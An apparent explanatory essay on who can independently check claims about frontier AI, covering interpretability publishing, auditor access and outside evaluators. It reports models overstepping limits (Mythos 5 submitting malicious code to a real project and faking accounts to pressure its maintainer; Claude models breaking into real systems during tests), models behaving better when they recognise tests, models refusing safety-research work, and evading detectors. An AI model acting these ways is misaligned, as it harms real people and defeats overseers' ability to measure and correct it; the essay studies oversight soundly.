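The probing study, though, came partly from inside a company. Kantamneni and Engels did it in Nanda's group at the MATS training programme, and Nanda and Rajamanoharan, both of Google DeepMind, were co-authors. By December 2025 Engels was writing with the Google DeepMind team, and by May 2026 Kantamneni was at Anthropic. Criticising a method that companies favoured evidently didn't stop companies from hiring the study's lead authors.

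Researchers in Luxembourg, Denmark and elsewhere were still publishing on sparse autoencoders throughout 2026, and Alibaba released a set for Qwen. If the field simply copied companies, work on them should have dropped after March 2025. Companies can probably get researchers to take up a method faster than they can get them to drop it. Some of the continued work may be due to delay, because a doctoral student can't change topic every time a company does. Companies had also just made the tools free and easy to use.

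One case can show that companies don't always lead, but not how often they do. Sparse autoencoders are also a biased choice of case because they became famous. Companies promote other methods that hardly anybody else takes up, and a history of successful methods leaves those out.

The return to neurons could provide a better test because it has only just begun. Neurons are already part of the model, so a university group with four GPUs could study them without training and storing a large autoencoder. Every few months, someone could count new papers on neurons, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, grouped by employer. Anthropic has released code for natural language autoencoders, along with trained versions for popular open models. If outsiders take up neurons and mostly ignore natural language autoencoders, the company's name can't be the whole explanation for what they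 study.

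## How do company publishing habits affect what others can check?

Several of the main results on sparse autoencoders first appeared outside academic journals and conferences. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on its own website, and Google DeepMind's team announced its negative results in a blog post. Anyone could read both, but repeating an experiment also requires access to the model. Other groups could repeat the Google DeepMind experiment because it used Gemma 2, which anyone can download, but nobody outside Anthropic could repeat its 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, whose weights are not public.

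### Where results appear

Interpretability researchers publish in at least five ways.

| Route | Who checks it first | What comes with it | In citation databases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | Outside referees, and the employer if the authors work at a company | Often code, sometimes data and weights | Usually |
| Preprint | The authors and their employer | Varies in the same way | Usually |
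| Company web journal | Colleagues, sometimes invited outsiders | Sometimes code, but not a closed model's weights | Only if it also appears elsewhere |
| Forum post | Often nobody, though readers comment afterwards | Varies widely | Rarely |
| System card (a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and tests) | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Rarely code, and no weights for a closed model | Rarely |

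Peer review is the most formal check. The review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues passed peer review before the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in September 2025. But referees mostly judge the written argument and rarely rerun experiments. If a paper is about a closed model, they usually have no more access to it than anyone else outside the company.

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes mostly in its own web journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated feed of the site, lists 55 items up to July 2026, including articles, videos and software. Nineteen are "Circuits Updates", collections of smaller results. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and expects never to write papers about some of them.

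Anthropic's publishing habits make its output hard to count. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, the database behind much of their study. They searched by institution, and OpenAlex includes most preprints, so it probably holds some Anthropic papers without linking them to the company. If they had relied on OpenAlex alone, they would have counted zero Anthropic papers instead of 62 and missed about 8,100 citations, only 7% of the citations they found for the five companies. The error would be far larger in a count of interpretability papers, because Anthropic wrote at least half of those that Delaney and colleagues found at three frontier companies.

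Strauss and colleagues also used company websites, but only Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so a research post from Anthropic could count while one from Google DeepMind could not. They also left out system cards, where companies report some of their tests on new models.

Some Thread articles reach the databases later. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models detect when researchers inject a concept into their activations. It appeared on the Thread in October 2025 and as a preprint in January 2026, so a count based on preprints would put it in the wrong year.

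### Checking one study of Claude

In July 2026 Anthropic published Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* on the Thread. It reports that Claude has a small set of internal representations, which the researchers call the J-space, that it can describe, control and reason with, while most of its processing happens automatically. They compare the J-space to the brain's global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory makes a few pieces of information at a time available to many of the brain's systems.

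They found the J-space with the Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens, it converts a middle-layer activation into scores for possible words, but it first estimates what the later layers would usually do to that activation:

1. Measure how much a tiny change in each number of a middle-layer activation would change each number in the final layer. If raising one number by 0.01 raises a final number by 0.02, the rate is 2.
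2. Do this for many texts and average the rates. The resulting grid of numbers is the average Jacobian.
3. Multiply a new activation by this grid, then convert the result into scores for possible words.

According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still held normal conversations but lost its more complex abilities.

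Anthropic released code for the lens and a demonstration on open-weight models, but not Claude's weights. This limits what an outsider can do:

- They can repeat the calculations on the open models in the demonstration. They can also ask Claude about France, as long as Anthropic still offers the version in the study, but its answers won't reveal whether the J-space was involved.
- They can read, change or block the J-space only in another model. For example, they could replace "France" with "Japan" in Llama's activations and see whether the answers change to Tokyo, the yen and Asia.
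- They can't test whether blocking the J-space affects Claude as reported, or whether the published examples are typical of Claude.

Some people have already tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings on other models. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes Neel Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on another.

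The developer of *JLence* rebuilt the lens from the written description and ran it on Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion weights, using one Apple computer. To check the calculation, the developer nudged activations slightly and compared the real change with the predicted one, which agreed to within about 1–2%. This is good evidence that the code calculates the lens correctly, but it isn't evidence that the models have a workspace. (The developer wrote that no public code existed, so the project probably began before Anthropic released its own. That makes it a more independent check.)

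The neuroscientist Erik Hoel pointed out that Anthropic's code, applied to open-weight models, shows no clear division of their layers into the input, workspace and output zones that the study describes. Anthropic may have read too much into Claude's activations, or Claude may have these zones while the open models don't. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't run the deciding experiment on Claude.

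Anthropic sought outside opinions before publishing its report applying global workspace theory to Claude. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions. They helped develop the theory, so they were well placed to find mistakes in how Anthropic applied it. But Anthropic chose the reviewers, and they could not reject the report.

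Outsiders can check a method more thoroughly when they already know the right answer. Anthropic introduced a method for tracing a model's steps in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which used an 18-layer model. Goodfire then tried the method on GPT-2, using a task that earlier researchers had already explained: judging whether one number is greater than another. The method recovered interesting structure with little human guidance, though Goodfire saw hints that it divides the computation into different parts than other methods do.

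A company can also release the model it studied. OpenAI did this for a small model in which most of the weights are zero, a design meant to make circuits easier to find. Anyone can download it or browse its components through Neuronpedia's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. Outsiders can test OpenAI's claims on this model, but it is not one of the models OpenAI sells.

### Speed and isolation

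People who publish informally say that academic review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world", according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in the AI publication Transformer. Anthropic's exchange with Dehaene and Naccache began in late May, and the study was out by 6 July.

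Review at computer science conferences also has a poor reputation. The work is unpaid and difficult, and enough referees hand it to chatbots that ICML expanded its ethics rules to condemn the practice. Forums such as LessWrong can offer faster and more detailed criticism. A web journal can include interactive figures that let readers explore far more examples than a printed paper can hold, and it can publish small or inconclusive results that would never become papers.

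The main criticism is that informal publishing cuts researchers off from earlier academic work. Academics made this point when they complained that newcomers were reinventing probing. Outsiders must also earn the trust of existing members before they can join the AI Alignment Forum, according to Transformer, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. They tended to reply that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy. The first reply is the most worrying for outside checking, because people who work together are less likely than outsiders to notice a mistake they share.

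Some commenters on the Transformer article thought it was a few years out of date. One wrote that most participants in the MATS training programme now publish at a main conference. The commenter gave no figures, but the claim is consistent with the large number of MATS papers at recent conferences and the rapid growth in submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop.

Academic interpretability work reaches people outside the specialty. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured its influence on natural language processing. They collected every paper from the field's two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, then added the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them, 185,384 in all. A classifier sorted the cited and citing papers by topic, and was right 78% to 88% of the time in identifying interpretability and analysis,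 a broad category that also includes studies of behaviour.

To keep a few famous papers from dominating the citation comparison, they calculated how often a random interpretability paper had more citations than a random paper on another topic from the same year. For 2023, the interpretability paper had more citations than the machine translation paper 57% of the time. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better that year.

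Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the topic, though this was also true of other topics. Mosbach and colleagues also found the shortest chain of citations between each pair of papers and scored each paper by how often it was a link in these chains. By this measure, interpretability was the second most central topic, after large language models.

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in language processing, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability. Of that group, 60% said interpretability gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can do. Only nine of the 138 said it didn't affect their work. The researchers recruited respondents through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, so people who like interpretability were probably more likely to answer. Still, respondents who worked on interpretability rated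 its contribution to progress lower than the others did, which is not what we would expect if they were simply promoting their field.

These results support publishing through academic venues, but they don't show that informal work has less influence. Mosbach and colleagues didn't compare companies with universities or preprints with blog posts, and their conference data end in 2023, before companies did much of their work on large models.

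### What companies don't publish

Google DeepMind seems to be publishing less than it used to. Strauss and colleagues found that several institutions published less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and that its shift from pure research to building Gemini probably contributed.

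The fall in output could partly reflect how papers are counted. Output also dropped noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington, which had no commercial chatbot to protect. When credit for each paper is split among its authors, a company's total falls if its papers have more outside authors, even if its staff write just as many. Work that moved from preprints to the company's blog would also be missing from the data.

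In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer research today (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

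Researchers said that Google DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by its own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The company replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

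Nolan also describes data from Zeki, a company that tracks technical staff. Zeki's founder suggests that the stricter rules made Google DeepMind less attractive to researchers. In 2022–23, DeepMind accounted for 49% of the AI research and engineering hires that Zeki tracked across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. But staff also mentioned low morale and better offers elsewhere. Of those who left in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so freedom to publish probably wasn't the main reason most of them left.

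None of this reporting is specifically about interpretability. The interpretability team published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, just before the Financial Times story, so the company evidently doesn't suppress every negative finding. But those results were about a research method, not a flaw in Gemini.

An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and posts for anything unflattering, and that most of their feedback was about appearances. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start. If this one person's account is accurate, a count of blocked papers would miss much of the review's effect.

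Outsiders can't correct for selective publishing by checking papers more carefully. Suppose a company's researchers finish 20 studies of its models, and 10 of the studies have reassuring results. The company approves nine of the reassuring studies and three of the others for publication. Outsiders see 12 studies, of which 75% are reassuring. They could replicate all 12 and still overestimate how often the company's studies had reassuring results.

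Former employees might describe what is missing, but some have signed contracts that restrict criticism of the company. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that staff at Google DeepMind in London were objecting to such terms in November 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google answered that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has removed it from new contracts. Researchers understandably want the old contracts changed too, since a company could later enforce a clause it now ignores.

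### Should interpretability results be public at all?

Some interpretability researchers want to keep certain results private for a different reason. They worry that understanding models makes it easier to build more powerful ones, and that those models could arrive before people learn to make them safe.

Much of the debate took place in 2023, and the usual example was Anthropic's work on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in a text. If "Colosseum" followed "the" a few lines ago, an induction head makes "Colosseum" more likely after the next "the". At least two papers on improving language models cited this work as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed it. Sceptics replied that most clever changes to a model's design stop mattering once developers have more data and computing power.

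Potts gives a broader example while defending the field. Researchers studied how attention behaves inside models, including why some tokens attract a lot of it for no obvious reason, and their findings led to many basic improvements. Potts considers this a success, but someone who wants AI development to slow down could reasonably see it as a warning.

The survey by Mosbach and colleagues suggests that interpretability research had a modest effect on model development up to 2024. Of the five areas they asked about, respondents thought interpretability mattered least for engineering large language models, and 31% said it wasn't important there at all. Mosbach and colleagues also found that the most influential papers on other topics cited interpretability findings but weren't driven by them. This is only weak reassurance, because a company that used an interpretability result to improve its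 next model might not tell anyone.

Another risk of publishing a way to detect deception is that developers could train a model against the detector, deliberately or not, until the model passes the test without becoming honest. The method can't be withdrawn once it is online.

The case for publishing is that the problem is too hard for a few small teams. Newcomers and academics can't build on unpublished work, and researchers tend to be more careful when strangers will read their work. Nanda argued that people new to the field worry too much about accidentally speeding up AI, and that choosing good projects matters more than deciding afterwards what to release. If a result would be harmful to publish, the researcher should probably have worked on something else.

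Others proposed a compromise in which researchers share risky results with a small trusted group first and publish the rest widely. This would let some experts look for mistakes. But the group would probably consist mostly of people who already know each other, and many would work at frontier companies, so it would provide little independent checking.

When a company withholds an interpretability result that could help others build stronger models, outsiders can't tell whether it did so for safety or to keep an advantage over competitors. The company could announce each year how many interpretability results it had withheld and why, without describing them. Readers would then know how incomplete the published evidence was, though they would still have to take the company's word for its reasons.

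## Who can independently check claims about frontier systems?

Anyone checking a company's claims about its own model needs access to the evidence and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings. Many people have only one of these. A university group, for example, can publish what it likes about Claude but can't read the model's activations. Anthropic's interpretability team has that access, but its members work for Anthropic and may not be free to publish findings the company dislikes.

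### Safety evidence from inside a model

A company's system card for a new model mostly reports how the model behaved in tests, but some safety evidence now comes from the model's internals. For example, Anthropic claimed, based on natural language autoencoders, that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic developed the method, applied it to its own model and chose which examples to publish.

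To check the claim, an outsider would need activations from the same version of Opus 4.6, an autoencoder trained on that model, and the transcripts of the tests. To find out whether recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, they would also need permission to change activations.

As with the J-space, outsiders can't check Anthropic's reading of Opus 4.6 by trying the method on open models. A mistake would be hard to spot, because an English description could be good enough to rebuild the activation from and still include details the model never represented.

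The claim matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of the tests it recognises, and it recognises 80% of them. A tester would measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%,

less than a third of the real rate. Someone who could tell from the activations which tests the model had recognised could set those aside and measure 10% in the rest. (This assumes that the reading is accurate and that the tests the model recognised don't differ from the others in some other important way.)

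### What behavioural tests can miss

The best-known argument for giving auditors more access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues. They compare black-box access with white-box access and with "outside-the-box" access, which is access to information about how a company trained and deployed a model, including its training data, documentation and internal test results.

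White-box access lets an auditor attack the model more effectively. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any string of 20 tokens, added to a prompt, makes a model ignore its safety training. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> such strings. An auditor with only black-box access has to guess, while one with gradients can estimate which substitutions would help and try those first. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can also find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. And an auditor who can read activations may notice a problem that none of the test prompts triggered.

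Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had. An auditor who finds nothing wrong after a week of chatting with a model has shown much less than one who finds nothing wrong after a month with access to its weights.

The reply is that observing a model's behaviour is often enough to check a claim about it. If a model does something harmful, people can see that it is capable of harm without examining its activations. The flattery that Potts described in GPT-4o is an example. Users also care much more about what a model does than about how it computes it.

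This reply works well for showing that a problem exists but less well for ruling one out. If a tester runs an exercise 43 times and sees no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be almost 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More runs would lower that figure, but only for situations like the exercise. White-box methods such as probes and sparse autoencoders can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. So auditors have good reason to want both kinds of evidence, particularly when a company claims that a model is safe.

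### Two accounts of one incident

The figure of 43 comes from a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems.

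In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the simulation and took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted but still called the incident serious.

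AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the model's behaviour on 23 October. For AISI's, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the evaluation as a simulation:

1. They ran Mythos 5 and other models in the simulated version and recorded what the models did.
2. They examined the models' reasoning about whether the people they were targeting were real.
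3. They asked the models directly about what the exercise allowed, and compared the answers with the models' actions.

Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it answered that an attack would harm real people when asked directly. In some runs, the researchers told it that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but AISI found that this didn't lower the attack rate. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though Mythos 5's were especially prominent.

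Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour, such as an attack, as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because the model's stated reason was often a bad one. The findings also support the view that behavioural evidence can be enough, since they all come from what the models did and wrote.

The models' behaviour was less helpful in explaining an apparent improvement. Newer Claude models attacked less often but mentioned more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

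An experiment on the models' internals could help settle this. Researchers would find the activation pattern that represents being in a test, suppress it, and run the exercise again. Because suppressing any pattern can damage a model, they would also need to suppress random patterns of the same size for comparison. If the newer models went back to attacking, awareness of the test probably explained most of the improvement. If they still behaved well, better training would be the more likely explanation. Anthropic can run this experiment at any time, but AISI can run it only if Anthropic gives it access.

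Having two accounts is still better than having one, especially since each organisation had an interest in the answer. Anthropic built the model that attacked people, and AISI ran the test that gave it an internet connection. An analysis that focuses on the model's alignment makes the test's design look less important, and vice versa. AISI published a report on its own part in the incident and has since changed its security.

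### Who has access now

Access to closed models depends heavily on who is asking.

| Group | What they can usually get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Some models before release, or with safety filters off | The company has to agree |
| Evaluators working with a company | Staff interviews, internal records and tools, sometimes special versions of models | The company picks the evaluators and can often withhold or redact evidence |
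| Academics | Commercial interfaces, plus special programmes for approved users | Activations are usually off limits |
| The public | Chat windows and commercial interfaces | Safety filters stay on, and activations are off limits |

Early access to a model can be valuable even without access to its activations, because the developer can still address problems that testers find before release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research.

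The second group has grown quickly. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has worked with on trial risk assessments. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called on the other frontier companies to do the same. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating the company, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face.

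*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees got equipment and office space from Anthropic, which can require them to redact sensitive findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. METR can therefore publish a conclusion that Anthropic dislikes, but Anthropic can stop it from publishing some of the reasons.

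### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is a good test of this kind of arrangement. An outside team that examined a company's interpretability results would probably face similar rules, although METR's assessment wasn't about interpretability and relied mainly on records and interviews.

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for just over eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR got more access than it expected. Anthropic could refuse individual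 requests, but METR saw scores for unreleased models. METR didn't ask to try those models itself.

The estimate of a doubling covered only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Its main analysis of test scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable versions of the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for this gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors'.

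Because the range is so wide, readers need the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

METR had negotiated some protection against this. It could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These terms are much better than silent removal, because readers at least know where the gaps are.

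But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Most of the team, but not all, agreed on the estimate of about double. Because the evidence is redacted, readers can't tell whether they would have sided with the majority. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic has asked readers for the same kind of trust before. When Claude Mythos Preview was far more capable than its predecessors, the company attributed the gains to human researchers, not to help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation that its most direct evidence, interviews with the people involved, was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail so that they could judge the claim, but the public could only decide whether to trust the reviewers.

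### What outside access has turned up

Outside evaluators have nevertheless found things that readers of Anthropic's public reports would have missed.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and the company acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models posed a low catastrophic risk but concludes that they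 had plausibly crossed the threshold.

METR had been harsher about the previous report, from February. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The evidence included a survey of Anthropic staff, and METR objected to its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

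A developer can find its own errors while preparing for an outside check. In July 2026, after using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. METR had not yet found anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

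These examples involve missing records, badly designed surveys and the wording of public statements. Someone has to be inside the company, or at least on its mailing list, to catch such problems, but they don't need to read activations. Checking the claim about Opus 4.6 would require access to both the company's records and the model's internals.

### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring access to internals. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, which sets out a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the teams that evaluate their most capable models "adequate access," including, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safety measures. They must also consider the security risks of greater access.

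The code applies this standard to all evaluation teams, including a company's own. It also expects signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators, but allows exceptions, such as when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. An evaluator could reasonably argue that checking a claim about activations requires access to them. The company could reply that behavioural tests are adequate, or that the security risk is too high. The code does not give an academic who wants to check a system card the right to patch an activation in Claude.

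American arrangements rely more on promises. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that a June executive order also called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models shortly before release. Running a model early is useful, but it doesn't by itself let evaluators read the model's activations. California requires large frontier developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing a new model, but a company can comply by reporting that it involved none.

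### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic's criteria for independence, announced in October, exclude evaluators who own shares in the company they are assessing or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence. It took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR also acknowledges that several companies have given it access and tokens for its research and engineering.

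Free tokens are a minor conflict of interest, since METR could presumably buy its own. Access to Anthropic's records is harder to replace because evaluators can't get them anywhere else. An evaluator whose work depends on those records may hesitate to publish something that could end the arrangement. This is close to operational dependence, even if no money changes hands.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse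 itself under the rules for financial auditors, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, because Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR and a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges's argument about social ties is weaker as a prediction of what METR will publish, because METR has publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports in the same year. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion both times, which could mean that the conclusion was right or that METR gives the company the benefit of the doubt. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and this is why auditors have strict rules about personal ties.

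Developers can also fool honest evaluators. METR wrote that the practices used in an earlier review wouldn't have held up against a developer who tried to game them. One person working for half a year can find a miscounted survey answer, but probably not something that a company with thousands of staff has decided to hide.

Evaluators also have career ties to AI companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, as did some of Goodfire's founding team. This experience is valuable because few people who haven't worked at a frontier company know where to look inside one. Future jobs may be a bigger problem than past ones. A young evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic in two years has a reason to be tactful about the company now, and conflict-of-interest forms don't cover jobs that people only hope to get.

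Commercial evaluators raise the more familiar problem of financial interest. Accenture partners with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude, so it earns money when businesses trust the model. Anthropic's criteria don't have to exclude Accenture, since the firm is far too big to depend on one partner, but the partnership gives it a stronger incentive to favor Claude than a few free tokens would.

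Academics mostly avoid contracts like these, but companies may influence them in other ways. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies could shape regulation to serve their interests. Ten named academic capture, in which companies influence the research that policymakers rely on, for example through funding. Only agenda-setting (15) and direct advocacy (13) came up more often. The interviews show that well-informed people worry about academic capture, but they don't measure how common it is.

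Contracts matter most when evaluators find something bad. An evaluator needs to know beforehand who owns the findings, how long the company can delay their publication, what it can remove, and whether the evaluator can mention the removals. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could disclose that redactions existed. A professor who takes leave to work at a company may have none of these rights, even though both arrangements might look like "external collaboration" in a system card.

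### Leave, or stay inside?

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many interpretability researchers followed this advice, outside evaluators would have many more people to hire from. These researchers would know how a company stores its transcripts, which tests it relies on and which questions it would prefer not to answer.

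Researchers at an AI company would lose their access to its models' internals on the day they left. A researcher who helped read Opus 4.6's activations at Anthropic could go on studying Llama elsewhere, but couldn't check whether the next Claude model recognises tests.

Outside checks also depend on who stays at AI companies. METR's assessment drew on interviews with about fifteen employees who could explain what the numbers meant. If the employees who care most about safety all left, the next evaluators would have to interview people with less reason to volunteer problems.

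People who think safety researchers should leave AI companies can argue that safety staff make a company look more responsible than it is, that some safety research also helps the company build stronger models, and that employees often can't publish what they find. People who think they should stay can answer that an employee who notices a problem before release may get it fixed within a week, while an outsider may never hear of it.

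Much of this disagreement depends on what access people would have after leaving. If outsiders could run the same experiments on a closed model as employees, a researcher who left would give up little besides pay and computing power. As long as only employees can run them, each researcher has to choose between seeing the evidence and being free to talk about it. The choice also depends on the job, because someone who examines a model's activations before its release would be hard to replace from outside, while someone who develops new methods on open models could do almost the same work at a university.

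### What would make outside checks easier?

A research interface like NDIF's, but for closed models, would be the most direct way to check claims like the one about Opus 4.6. An outsider could submit new prompts, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations, suppress the pattern that represents being tested and see how the model's behaviour changed. They would need to choose the prompts themselves, because otherwise they could only confirm the company's own examples.

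Companies' main objection is security. An interface could leak details of a model's design or help an attacker find ways around its safeguards. Evaluators are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive in either case but regards both as near misses.

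These incidents are a better argument against sending weights to evaluators than against giving them an interface, because a company can cancel a stolen key but can't take back stolen weights. It can also limit how much data an interface returns and keep a record of every request. Companies may build much of this for their own use, because they will want to depend less on trusting each employee. If so, letting outsiders use it would add fairly little cost.

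Equal model access would give approved safety researchers a company's strongest models at the same time as its employees, with the same safety filters removed. Companies often use new models internally before anyone else can, and the filters on the public versions sometimes block legitimate research. After the release of Claude Fable 5, one researcher complained that the filters had stopped work on tiny experimental models, though another had no such trouble on similar projects. OpenAI has already given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions for a pre-release evaluation.

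This would help outsiders test behaviour and do research faster, but it wouldn't by itself let them read activations. It also carries a risk. The Mythos 5 incident happened because an outside evaluator had a powerful model with its cyber safeguards off and an open internet connection. Companies can fairly ask for strict security before they give outsiders another such model, though Anthropic's own tests also produced four similar incidents. A company could start with a few well-protected groups, which would add far fewer people than the number of employees who already have access.

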